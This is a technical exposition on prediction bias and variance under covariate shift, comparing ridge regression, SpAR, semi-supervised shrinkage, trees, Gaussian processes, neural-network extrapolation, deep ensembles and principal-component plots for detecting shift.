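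For a single direction, the best penalty is $\sigma^2/b^2$. It doesn't depend on the test variance, which multiplies the bias and variance terms equally. With $b = 0.5$ the best penalty is 4, and the error falls to 0.20. With $b = 2$ it is 0.25, and the error falls to 0.80. Some positive penalty therefore always gives a lower error than least squares, but finding it requires knowing roughly how large the coefficient is.

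The shift changes the best penalty when several directions share one. Timmermans and Alvarez show that the best shared penalty depends on how the true coefficients line up with the principal directions. If the true coefficient is 2 along the wide direction and 0.5 along the thin one, the best penalty without a shift is about 1.4. When the test variance of the thin direction rises to 1, errors there count for much more, and the best penalty rises to about 3.6. Someone who chose the penalty by testing on held-out training data would still aim for 1.4.

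Averaging several models can also act as shrinkage. When training data come from several sources with different inputs, one option is to fit a model to each source and average the predictions. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Ramchandran and Mukherjee, 2026) compares this with a single ridge regression on all the data, assuming every source has the same linear relation between inputs and output. It proves that the single regression has lower error in large samples if the true coefficients are random with no preferred direction and each method uses its best penalties. Differences in the inputs alone are therefore a poor reason to split the data.

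They find an exception when there is no penalty and the total number of examples equals the number of coefficients. The single fit then has extremely high variance. Each separate model has fewer examples than coefficients, so it uses the smallest coefficients that fit its data, and this implicit shrinkage keeps its variance down.

### Choosing which directions to drop

Ridge regression shrinks a thin direction by the same amount whether or not the test inputs vary along it. Eyre and colleagues instead use the test inputs, without their labels, to choose which directions to examine and possibly drop. They call their method the Spectral Adapted Regressor, or SpAR, and apply it to the last layer of a trained neural network:

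1. Compute the network's features for the training and test inputs, and fit the last layer to the training labels by least squares.
2. Find the principal directions of the test features. For each direction $j$, calculate the *variance loss* $V_j = \sigma^2\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_j/s_i$, which is that direction's share of the error in Theorem 3.1.
3. Estimate the *bias loss* $B_j = b_j^2\,t_j$, which is the error from setting the coefficient along that direction to zero. Here $b_j$ is the true coefficient along direction $j$.
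4. Drop the directions where the estimated bias loss is small enough compared with the variance loss.

The test features are uncorrelated along their own principal directions, so the total squared error is the sum of $V_j$ over the directions we keep and $B_j$ over those we drop. If we knew every $V_j$ and $B_j$, the best choice would be to drop every direction where $V_j$ is larger than $B_j$.

The difficulty is that $B_j$ depends on the unknown true coefficient. Replacing $b_j$ by its least-squares estimate $\hat b_j$ gives $\hat B_j = \hat b_j^2\,t_j$, which is too large by $V_j$ on average, because noise inflates the square. If the true coefficient is zero and the noise is normal, $\hat B_j/V_j$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. It then exceeds 1 about 32% of the time, so a direct comparison would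 often keep a useless direction. SpAR therefore drops direction $j$ if

$$\hat B_j \le q_\alpha V_j,$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the value that a chi-squared variable stays below with probability $\alpha$. Eyre and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.999$, which gives $q_\alpha \approx 10.8$.

$t_j$ appears on both sides of this inequality and cancels, which leaves a significance test. SpAR keeps a direction only if its estimated coefficient is more than 3.3 standard errors from zero. The test inputs determine which directions SpAR tests, but how much they vary along a direction doesn't affect whether SpAR drops it. Eyre and colleagues suggest that future work could make $\alpha$ depend on the amount of spectral inflation.

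In the thin direction of the two-input example, the standard error is 1. If the noise is normal with known variance and the true coefficient is 0.5, SpAR drops the direction 99.7% of the time, and its expected error is 0.28, compared with 1 for least squares. If the true coefficient is 2, SpAR still drops the direction 90% of the time, and its expected error is 3.9. With a coefficient of 5, it drops the direction only 4% of the time, but the error is 25 each time it does, so the expected error is 1.9. The rule works well if thin directions usually have small coefficients.

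### How much SpAR helps

In one of the two-input simulations where least squares had an average squared error of 2.54 million, SpAR dropped the second direction and fitted a function nearly identical to the true one. In the simulation without a shift, it left the least-squares fit unchanged. Principal component regression, which here always drops the second training direction, did about as well as SpAR in the shifted simulations but much worse in the unshifted one.

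The gains on real data were much smaller. Eyre and colleagues tried SpAR on the networks that predict crime rates and the reaction times of video-game players. The table gives root-mean-square errors on the shifted test data, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | Ordinary training | Exact least squares | SpAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction times, all players | 6.27 | 6.88 | 6.05 |
| Reaction times, worst group | 8.93 | 11.16 | 8.32 |
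| Crime rates, all communities | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.133 |
| Crime rates, worst group | 0.166 | 0.175 | 0.163 |

For reaction times, SpAR's average error is 12% below that of exact least squares but only 4% below that of ordinary training. Because SpAR starts from the least-squares solution, much of its benefit comes from removing the variance that exact least squares adds. The improvement of 0.22 over ordinary training is also smaller than the standard deviation across training runs (0.38).

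SpAR sometimes made predictions worse. When Eyre and colleagues tuned the network's training settings, ordinary training had an average error of 5.92 on reaction times. SpAR raised this to 6.08, though it slightly lowered the worst-group error, from 8.31 to 8.19. They also tried SpAR on networks trained with C-Mixup, which adds blends of training examples with similar outputs. With C-Mixup's original settings, SpAR raised the average error on crime rates from 0.131 to 0.133.

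On two image tasks, predicting the rotation angle of clothes or chairs, SpAR lowered the error for all four training methods tested, but by only 0.5% to 4%. On PovertyMap, the satellite-image task, it barely changed the average rank correlation between predicted and actual wealth (0.793 before and 0.794 after). In the worst-predicted group, the correlation rose from 0.497 to 0.512, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 across the five ways of splitting the countries.

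Another approach is to train the network so that its features look similar on training and test inputs. On PovertyMap, two established methods of this kind, DANN and Deep CORAL, had worst-group correlations of 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.50 for ordinary training. SpAR reached 0.51 using the same kind of unlabelled data. It also takes only about 40 minutes on a task where training the network takes over three hours.

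The gains may be modest partly because the shift in these datasets is not purely covariate shift. The network's features discard some of the information in the images, so the relation between features and wealth may differ between countries, and dropping directions does not correct the resulting error. The results also depend on $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, SpAR drops every direction and predicts zero for every input, and on reaction times, values very close to 1 gave very poor results for the worst group.

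### Shrinking the predictions on unlabelled inputs

A gentler way to use the test inputs is to shrink the predictions on them. Ryan and Culp (2015), in *On Semi-Supervised Linear Regression in Covariate Shift Problems*, start from the elastic net, a linear regression that penalizes both the absolute values and the squares of the coefficients. They subtract the training average from the outputs, so that a prediction of zero corresponds to that average. They then add a penalty on the squared predictions for the unlabelled test inputs, which has the same effect as adding them to the training set with made-up labels of zero.

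The method has several tuning parameters, but its simplest version has only one, $\gamma$, the strength of the new penalty. Take a direction that is a principal direction of both sets of inputs, with training sum of squares $s$ and test sum of squares $t$. The method multiplies the least-squares coefficient along it by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \gamma\,t/s}.$$

The ratio $t/s$ also determines the prediction variance, so the method shrinks most where least squares is least reliable. Suppose the two-input example has 100 test points, in which both inputs have variance 1, and $\gamma = 0.01$. The coefficient along the thin direction then shrinks by half and the one along the wide direction by 1%, just as in ridge regression with a penalty of 1. But if there is no shift, the thin coefficient also shrinks by only 1%, whereas ridge regression would still halve it.

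Whether this shrinkage helps depends on the true coefficients. Ryan and Culp call them "lucky" if the true outputs at the test inputs stay close to the training average, and "unlucky" if the test inputs have moved in a direction that changes the output a lot. But they prove that a small enough amount of shrinkage improves on least squares whatever the coefficients are. If the starting point is ridge regression, which has already shrunk the coefficients, they prove an improvement only when the noise variance exceeds a threshold that depends on the true coefficients.

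Their simulations used 1,000 inputs, only ten of which affected the output, with 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled examples. In the test data, those ten inputs were higher by 10, or about 16 training standard deviations. In the lucky case, five of the ten coefficients were positive and five were negative, so the effects cancelled and the average output did not change. In the unlucky case, all ten were positive, and the average output rose by about 158.

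| Noise variance | Lucky: elastic net error | Lucky: improvement | Unlucky: elastic net error | Unlucky: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.91 | 18% | 15.05 | −2.6% |
| 5.0 | 1.25 | 26% | 15.19 | −1.7% |
| 7.5 | 1.61 | 33% | 15.30 | −1.5% |

The errors are root-mean-square errors of the standard elastic net, and the improvements come from adding the extra penalty. In the unlucky case, the error is probably mostly bias, because tripling the noise variance hardly changes it. If it were mostly variance caused by noise, it would have risen by about 70%. The elastic net already shrinks each coefficient a little, and when all ten inputs move by 10, these small shortfalls add up.

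Ryan and Culp point out that lucky directions far outnumber unlucky ones. With ten relevant inputs that all move together, nine independent directions are lucky and one is unlucky. But this count matters only if every direction is equally likely. People often study a shift because they expect it to change the outcome. For example, a model of rainfall in a warmer climate would be of little use if it assumed that rainfall stays near its historical average.

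They also ran ten tests with one simulated and eight real datasets, and their method had a lower error than the standard elastic net in every test. When they trained on cars with at most four cylinders and predicted the fuel economy of cars with more, the error fell from 8.3 to 6.7 miles per gallon. When they predicted how easily compounds pass from the blood into the brain, using 52 labelled compounds and 135 inputs, it fell from 1.68 to 0.65. The smallest gain was 0.1%, on a heart-disease dataset. These tests used a single split of each dataset, so they show little about how much the gains would vary.

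Cross-validation sets the strength of the extra penalty by repeatedly holding out some labelled examples and measuring the error on them. These examples come from the training distribution, so the error on them gives little indication of whether the coefficients are unlucky. In the unlucky simulations, the best possible settings would have improved on the elastic net by 2% to 5%, but cross-validation chose settings that performed slightly worse than the elastic net.

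### Telling the two apart in practice

Prediction variance can be estimated without test labels, usually with the bootstrap. Each of a few hundred rounds draws a new training set of the same size from the original, with replacement, then refits the model and predicts at $x_0$. The spread of these predictions approximates the spread across fresh training sets. To include the randomness of training a neural network, each refit should also use a new random starting point.

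The bootstrap does not reveal bias, because every refit uses the same model family and the same amount of shrinkage. In the example with the bent curve, the line's bootstrap predictions at $x_0 = 10$ would have a standard deviation of about 1, and the quadratic's about 7. Someone looking only at these figures would choose the line, which has the larger error. Similarly, increasing a ridge penalty always makes the bootstrap predictions agree more closely, even when the added bias outweighs the drop in variance.

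Labels from the test region can reveal bias. A single outcome at $x_0 = 10$ would differ from the line's prediction by 9.9 on average, while noise and prediction variance together have a standard deviation of only about 1.4. A gap of 10 is therefore strong evidence that the line is biased. For the quadratic, the corresponding standard deviation is about 7, so a gap of 10 would not be surprising even without bias. More labels at the same input average out the noise but not the prediction variance, because they are all compared with the same fitted model's prediction.

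Labels from the training region can sometimes show that a model is misspecified. A standard test at the 5% significance level for a nonzero coefficient on $x^2$ would detect the bend 29% of the time with 100 examples and 81% of the time with 400. *Spectral Regularization for Regression Specification Testing* (2026) uses extra unlabelled inputs to make tests of a model's form more sensitive. In one simulated example, increasing the extra inputs from 50 to 800 raised the detection rate from 12% to 33% for a small departure from the assumed form, and from 58% to 98% for one twice as large. The extra inputs still helped when they came from a shifted distribution.

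But a departure that is too small to detect in the training region can still cause a large bias outside it. If the truth includes the term $0.01x^3$, a test for a cubic term with 100 examples would detect it about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% rate of false alarms. Yet this term gives the quadratic a bias of 9.7 at $x_0 = 10$. Without labels from that region, only outside knowledge can rule out such a term, such as a physical law that fixes the shape of the relation.

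Researchers can generate as many labels as they need in a simulation, so they could split the network's error of 2,167 in the simulated warm climate into bias and variance by retraining it on many fresh samples from the cold climate.

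## How do trees, Gaussian processes and neural networks behave far from their training data?

For least squares, leverage gives the prediction variance at any distance from the data. Other models divide their error between bias and variance differently, depending on how they predict where there are no training examples nearby. Many also output an uncertainty estimate, which may match neither the bias nor the variance.

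We can compare the three kinds of model directly on the bent curve $f(x) = x + 0.1x^2$. As before, the 100 training inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the noise variance is 1, and the true value at $x_0 = 10$ is 20.

### Trees and forests

A regression tree splits the input space into regions, called leaves, and predicts the average training output in each one. Every input beyond the last split falls in the same leaf, so the prediction stays constant there.

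Suppose the outermost leaf holds the ten largest training inputs. They average about 1.75 and their outputs about 2.1, so the tree predicts about 2.1 at $x_0 = 10$. The squared bias is 321. The prediction is an average of ten outputs, so noise gives it a variance of only 0.1.

A random forest averages many trees, each fitted to a bootstrap sample of the training data, and the spread of the trees' predictions is a common measure of uncertainty. In this example, the outermost leaf of every tree contains roughly the same few inputs, so the trees' predictions at $x_0 = 10$ have a standard deviation of roughly 0.4, but all of them are wrong by about 18.

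We can also estimate a forest's error by predicting each training example using only the trees whose bootstrap samples left it out. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) notes that these "out-of-bag" errors are a reasonable guide to test errors if training and test data come from the same source. Here they would give an estimated typical error only a little above 1, even at $x_0 = 10$.

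### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. Before any data arrive, the function has a mean $m$, which we take to be constant, and a covariance between its values at two inputs. A common choice of covariance is

$$k(x, x') = v_0 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $v_0$ is the prior variance and the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the values at two inputs become unrelated.

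Let $K$ hold the covariances between the training inputs, and $k_0$ those between $x_0$ and each training input. Given the training outputs $y$, the predicted mean and variance of $f(x_0)$ are

$$\mu(x_0) = m + k_0^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y - m), \qquad v(x_0) = v_0 - k_0^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_0.$$

Far from the data, every entry of $k_0$ approaches zero, so the prediction returns to $m$ and the reported variance rises to its maximum, $v_0$.

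The reported variance $v(x_0)$ is the prediction variance plus the squared bias, averaged over functions drawn from the prior. It is therefore a good guide to the error only if the true function looks like a typical draw. The prediction variance alone goes to zero far from the data. The prediction is $m$ plus a weighted sum of the training outputs' deviations from $m$, with weights $a = (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_0$, so redrawing the noise in those outputs gives it a variance of $\sigma^2\sum a_i^2$, and the weights go to zero far from the data.

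The five-point example has inputs from $-2$ to $2$ and $f(x) = 1 + 2x$, and we set $m = 1$, $v_0 = 9$ and $\ell = 1$.

| $x_0$ | True value | Average prediction | Prediction variance | Reported variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.2 | 0.63 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 13 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 9.0 |

At $x_0 = 6$ the prediction is wrong by 12 for every training set, which is four times the reported standard deviation of 3. The least-squares line had a variance of 3.8 there and no bias. In practice, people usually estimate $m$, $v_0$ and $\ell$ from the data. This makes the predictions vary a little more, but the reported variance still levels off. Adding a linear trend to the Gaussian process removes this limit.

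### Neural networks with few inputs

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units computes a piecewise linear function, which continues in a straight line beyond its last breakpoint. The slope of that line depends mostly on the training points near the edge of the data.

Comparing an ordinary line through the ten outermost points of the bent curve with other predictions at $x_0 = 10$ shows what this does to the error. The variances come from noise alone.

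| Prediction | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 100 outputs | 396 | 0.01 |
| Average of the ten outermost outputs (tree) | 321 | 0.1 |
| Line through the ten outermost points | 40 | 40 |
| Line through all 100 points | 98 | 1 |
| Quadratic through all 100 points | 0 | 50 |

The line fitted to the ten outermost points follows the curve's steeper slope near the edge, which reduces the bias. But ten points so close together give an imprecise estimate of the slope. In a real network the last piece has to join the others, so its slope would probably vary less than it does here.

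A neural network's predictions outside the training range depend on its activation function. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 64 hidden units to fit $x^2$ between $-3$ and $3$. A ReLU network with a slope of about 6 at the upper end of this range predicts roughly $6x - 9$ beyond it, or 27 at $x = 6$, where the true value is 36. Their network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off in both directions, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Their network with GELU, a smoothed ReLU common in language models, grew linearly on both sides. It predicted about 1,100 at $x = 200$ and 1,180 at $x = -200$, where the true value is 40,000.

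The same account also applies when extrapolation works. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network trained on $|x|$ extrapolates almost perfectly if the training range includes the corner at zero, because the true function has two linear pieces and the data cover part of each.

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that the output of a network with one input and sigmoid or tanh units converges exponentially to a constant on each side of the training range. The constants depend on the trained weights, so they can differ between retrained networks. They also need not be sensible defaults. For example, the plateaus near 20 are far above 3, the average of $x^2$ between $-3$ and $3$. The prediction variance of such a network stops growing with distance, but it is not guaranteed to be small.

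Dakhmouche and Gorji attribute poor extrapolation to building a network from many copies of the same kind of function. When they combined subnetworks of different depths, the mean squared error outside the training range fell from 1.17 to 0.08 on a sine wave and from 0.22 to 0.15 on a quadratic. On a tanh curve, which standard networks already fit well, the error rose from 0.002 to 0.008. On an electricity dataset, the gain was 23% in the shortest test window but only 1% in the longest.

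*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) starts from a formula for any smooth model trained by gradient descent with very small steps. The change in the prediction at $x_0$ during training is a weighted sum of the errors on the training examples. Each weight is the inner product, accumulated over training, of the prediction's gradients with respect to the model's parameters at $x_0$ and at the training example. If the gradient at $x_0$ is orthogonal to all the training gradients, the prediction there keeps its value from the random starting weights, whereas a Gaussian process would return to $m$. Inputs that are close together can have very different gradients, so ordinary distance is an imperfect guide to where this happens.

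### Do networks revert to the best constant?

Researchers have often described neural networks as erratic and overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose almost the opposite for networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers. Their hypothesis is that predictions move towards one constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is the best prediction that ignores the input:

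$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{c}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(c, y_i),$$

where $L$ is the loss that training minimizes. For squared error, this is the average training output. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class. With a Gaussian likelihood, where the network predicts both a mean and a variance, it is the mean and variance of all the training outputs.

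Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis with all three losses on eight datasets. Some shifts were artificial, such as corrupted photographs of objects and blurred photographs of faces. For the natural shifts, they trained on photographs and tested on sketches, trained on product images and tested on clip art, and trained on skin images from one country and tested on images from others. One dataset consisted of the text of Amazon reviews by different groups of customers.

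To measure each shift, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. The shift score is the average probability the classifier assigns to a test input being from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the constant for all three losses and both image and text networks.

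Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score can be high even when the network works well, if the test set is an unusual subset of the training data. The Amazon result is less convincing than the others because they kept only the test reviews that the network misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident on such reviews, and this alone would bring the predictions closer to the constant.

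Kang and colleagues also examined how the reversion happens. Each layer multiplies its features by a weight matrix and adds a bias term, a constant unrelated to statistical bias. In trained networks, the weight matrices act mainly on a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along them. The features of shifted inputs lie less along those directions, so they shrink in the later layers, and the bias terms then determine most of the output. They found that the output produced by the bias terms alone closely matched the best constant.

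The networks with a Gaussian likelihood predicted a larger variance as the shift grew. Shrinking features alone would not produce this, because they would pull the output towards zero whatever the best constant was.

Neural networks do not always revert to the constant prediction. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to fool the network, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. Networks that estimate age from faces reverted when the images were blurred, but when random pixels were corrupted they instead predicted higher ages, perhaps because the speckles resembled wrinkles.

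If a network reverts fully, its prediction variance is low, but its bias can be very high. On the bent curve, the average of all 100 outputs has a variance of 0.01 and a squared bias of 396 at $x_0 = 10$. A Gaussian-likelihood network that reverted there would predict a variance of about 2, the variance of the training outputs. Its predicted uncertainty would have risen but would still be far too low. Rocha and colleagues argue that reversion can be more dangerous than divergence, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value.

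Sometimes reverting to the constant is useful. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible response to an image. The reward was 1 for the right class, $-4$ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, the best constant prediction is $-3.5$ for each class and 0 for declining, so a network that reverts to these values declines. As the shift grew, this network declined more often, and it received more reward than a standard classifier, which never declined.

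### Which networks diverge and which revert?

Both patterns occur, but under different conditions. Rocha and colleagues suggest three: the number of inputs, whether the network has normalization layers that limit the size of its features, and whether its output is bounded. A classifier's probabilities, for example, cannot exceed 1, but they can still become overconfident. Rocha and colleagues cite a proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU classifiers give arbitrarily high confidence far from the data, because the differences between class scores keep growing along the last linear piece.

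Normalization is probably not essential to reversion. Kang and colleagues trained networks on images of digits and objects, with and without normalization, and the features shrank similarly in both cases.

The direction of the shift seems more important. A ReLU network without bias terms satisfies $f(cx) = c\,f(x)$ for any positive $c$, so doubling every input doubles the output. Blurring or rotating an image instead changes the pattern of the pixels but keeps their values in the usual range. Kang and colleagues' theory also limits the length of the input vector, so it describes unfamiliar patterns rather than larger and larger inputs. A network can therefore revert when the inputs form a new pattern but diverge when a familiar pattern is scaled up.

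A single input cannot form a new pattern. The rainfall networks have only three inputs, which tend to rise together as the planet warms, so their situation looks closer to that of the small networks fitted to $x^2$ than to that of the image classifiers.

### Do extra parameters help?

Random-feature regression is a simplified neural network that allows exact calculations. It passes the inputs through one layer with fixed random weights and uses ridge regression to fit only the output layer. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions* (2021), calculated its error under covariate shift when the numbers of inputs, features and training examples are all large.

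Tripuraneni and colleagues include the randomness in the training inputs, the noise and the first layer's weights in their variance. In a longer version of their paper, they explain that averaging over only some of these would move part of the variance into the bias. For networks, prediction variance therefore also includes the variation from starting with new random weights each time the network is trained.

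They rank shifts by how the test variance is spread across the principal directions of the training data. One shift is easier than another if its total test variance is no larger and the ratio of its test variance to the other's never decreases from directions with less training variance to those with more. Some pairs of shifts can't be ranked this way, so the ranking is partial. As with least squares, a shift can be easier than no shift and lower the error.

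If the total variance of the inputs stays the same, a harder shift never reduces the bias. It never reduces the total error either if the noise is small enough. For ReLU features and inputs with an average variance of 1, the noise variance must be at most about 0.36. But the prediction variance can rise as shifts become easier, and the ridge formula suggests why. Along one direction, the prediction variance is proportional to $s/(s+\lambda)^2$, which increases with $s$ as long as $s$ is smaller than the penalty $\lambda$. When shrinkage is strong, the prediction variance is therefore larger along the wide directions, and an easy shift puts more test inputs along them.

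The effect of extra features is clearest without a ridge penalty. Let $R$ be the number of features divided by the number of training examples. Once $R$ exceeds 1, the bias no longer depends on $R$, and the variance has the form

$$\frac{A}{R-1} + B,$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on the data and the shift but not on $R$. The variance is enormous when there are barely more features than examples. Going from 2 features per example to 11 reduces the first term from $A$ to $A/10$. Adding features averages out the randomness of the first layer's weights, so neither the variance nor the total error can increase. $A$ is also larger for harder shifts, so the gap between the shifted and unshifted error narrows too.

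$B$ remains no matter how many features we add. In the limit, with the total input variance unchanged, the model has the same error as linear ridge regression with a penalty that comes from the nonlinearity itself. It therefore keeps the bias caused by shrinkage.

The formula also predicts a straight-line relation between shifted and unshifted error as $R$ varies, with a slope of at least 1 for harder shifts and at most 1 for easier ones. Accuracies of real image classifiers show a similar pattern, with a fitted slope of 1.37 for greyscale images and 0.95 for images on which human labellers mostly agreed.

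These results assume normally distributed inputs with mean zero in both training and use, so the shift changes their spread but not their centre, whereas global warming moves the centre. The true relation is also linear, and in this limit the model can learn only linear functions, so we can learn little from the calculation about extending a curve beyond the data. If the shift changes the total variance of the inputs, Tripuraneni and colleagues find that extra features can even increase the bias. The first layer is also untrained, whereas the reversion that Kang and colleagues describe depends on trained weights.

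### Does ensemble disagreement grow with the shift?

A deep ensemble is a set of copies of a network, each trained from a different random starting point and with the examples in a different order. The spread of their predictions is a popular measure of uncertainty. All the copies train on the same data, so the spread omits the part of the prediction variance that comes from the sample. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) connects a Bayesian measure of model uncertainty to variation across fresh samples, but its proof assumes a large sample and a well-specified model.

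*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on neural networks used in place of engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares a new input with the training inputs. Its members may or may not disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

Several recent experiments found that ensemble members disagree more as the data move away from the training distribution. *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025) trained an ensemble on simulated measurements of a quantum system with one physical frequency, then changed the frequency in steps. The members' disagreement almost always rose as the frequency moved further from its training value. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports that averaging the members' El Niño forecasts helps more as the shift grows. With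 squared error, the gain from averaging equals the members' spread around their mean, so a larger gain implies more disagreement.

But disagreement between networks can grow with distance from the training data and still be too small to cover their errors. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) trained five networks on plasma data from the Alcator C-Mod fusion reactor and applied them to SPARC, a planned reactor. Their disagreement increased with Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the training mean relative to the spread of the data in each direction (rank correlation 0.73). The ensemble's uncertainty intervals still missed the true value too often for the most distant cases.

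In other experiments, the ensemble members agreed on wrong answers. Rocha and colleagues trained a ReLU ensemble on a function that falls with the square of the distance from a centre. Outside the training range, the disagreement was only 9% of the error, because the members all continued along similar straight lines. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found close agreement in networks that pass information between connected points, such as traffic sensors. Their errors grew under covariate shift, but ensembling improved the fit of the predicted probabilities by less than 3%.

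These failures are what we would expect when the error is mostly bias, which an ensemble, like the bootstrap, does not reveal.

### Making the reported uncertainty grow

One remedy is to add a component whose uncertainty rises with distance by design. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, do this for a single decision tree. Each split in their tree depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, with uncertain weights, so an input may reach different leaves on different draws of the weights. The variance of a prediction then has two parts:

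$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{leaf}}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid \text{leaf})\big]}_{\text{uncertainty within a leaf}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{leaf}}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid \text{leaf}]\big)}_{\text{uncertainty about the leaf}}.$$

With constant leaves, the first part is zero. The second is bounded, because every leaf value lies within the range of the training outputs. Andonovikj and colleagues therefore fit a Gaussian process in each leaf. Near the leaf's training inputs, the tree still predicts the leaf's average output. As the Mahalanobis distance from those inputs passes a threshold, the prediction and its variance switch smoothly to those of the Gaussian process.

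They tested the method on $y = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3$ plus a little noise, with training inputs between 0 and 1. The true output never exceeds 6 in the training range, but it averages 9.9 when the inputs lie between 1.3 and 2. A tree with constant leaves must therefore be too low by almost 4 on average. The new tree had a much lower error there, and its reported uncertainty rose as the test inputs moved away from the training range. But with the covariance function given earlier, the uncertainty levels off and the prediction eventually returns to the prior mean, so a low error at a distance of about 1 does not guarantee a low error at 10.

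On 20 datasets without a deliberate shift, the new tree had a lower error on 14, the same error on one and a higher error on five. The comparison is somewhat biased in the tree's favour, because Andonovikj and colleagues chose between two covariance functions by their error on the test data.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) instead proposes making the prior distribution of the model's parameters depend on both the training inputs and the new input. In a standard Bayesian model, the prior doesn't depend on the inputs the model will receive in use. The paper gives the example of a logistic regression in which one of two inputs never varies during training. The data then cannot separate that input's coefficient from the constant term, which matters when that input takes a new value.

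A fixed prior can also produce uncertainty that grows with distance. In a Bayesian straight-line model, as in least squares, uncertainty about the slope adds more to the prediction's uncertainty as $x_0$ moves away from the training data. The new prior also makes the distribution of the coefficients depend on the new inputs.

Slavutsky and Blei train their method without shifted data by drawing many small samples from the training set. By chance, some differ a lot from the full set and serve as simulated shifts. Given enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the real test distribution. However, their main guarantee requires the test support to lie within the training support, so it covers shifts towards rare inputs but not extrapolation.

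In one simulation, they trained on inputs between 0 and 0.5 and tested on inputs up to 1. Their method was the only one of four that captured how the spread of outcomes grew, but that spread was noise in the outcomes, so the test shows little about prediction variance. On three real regression datasets, their method's error was lower than or similar to the other methods' error. In each of these datasets, 10% of the training set came from the group of inputs that made up most of the test set.

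Slavutsky and Blei also argue that distance from the training data alone can be a misleading guide to uncertainty. Suppose a classifier has to find the boundary between two classes along one input. Training data close to the boundary are enough to classify distant inputs well, but training data from the two extremes leave the boundary's position between them uncertain.

Rocha and colleagues tested a repeating function, $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$, with training points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin and test points up to 4 units away. For 56% of the test points, the function repeats values that the training data cover, so anyone who knew its period could predict them. These points were on average further from the training data than the rest (1.16 units against 0.82), so a detector based on distance would flag them as more doubtful.

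## What does a principal-component plot of training and test inputs show, and what does it miss?

Distance from the training data is an imperfect guide to error, but we can measure it before any test outcomes are available. With two inputs, a scatter plot of the training and test sets is enough to show a shift. With twenty, there are 190 pairs to plot, and a shift can still be visible only when three or more inputs are considered together. A common shortcut is to plot both sets along the first two principal components of the training inputs.

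### Making the plot

1. Standardize each input in both sets by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation.
2. Find the principal components of the standardized training inputs, leaving the test inputs out.
3. Calculate how far each training and test input lies along each component. These positions are its scores.
4. Plot the first two scores of both sets on the same axes.

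The training cloud is then centred on zero, and its two scores are uncorrelated. The test cloud may have a different position, spread or tilt. In the temperature and water vapour example, if both inputs rise by one standard deviation, the test cloud moves 1.41 along the first component. If they instead become uncorrelated, the cloud's centre does not move, but its variance falls from 1.8 to 1 along the first component and rises from 0.2 to 1 along the second. If the standard deviation of temperature doubles while its correlation with vapour remains 0.8, the cloud tilts, and its two scores have a correlation of 0.78.

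Standardizing the test inputs by their own means and standard deviations would hide most of this, because the training and test clouds would both be centred on zero and every input would have variance 1 in each.

Fitting the components on the pooled training and test inputs is a less obvious mistake, because the shift then becomes part of the scale used to measure it. Suppose the two sets are the same size and their centres are a distance $d$ apart. Each centre is $d/2$ from the pooled mean, and the pooled standard deviation in that direction is at least $d/2$, so neither centre can be more than one pooled standard deviation from the pooled mean, however large the shift. Pooled components also change whenever new test inputs arrive, so plots from different years are hard to compare. A large shift adds to the pooled variance, so the components tend to point along it. They can therefore help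 to find a shift, but not to measure how far it goes beyond the training data.

### Distance, leverage and reconstruction error

The simplest number to take from the plot is an input's distance from the training centre, $\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}$, where $z_i$ is its score on component $i$. A distance of 5 is hard to interpret by itself, so we can convert it to a percentile, the percentage of training inputs closer to the centre.

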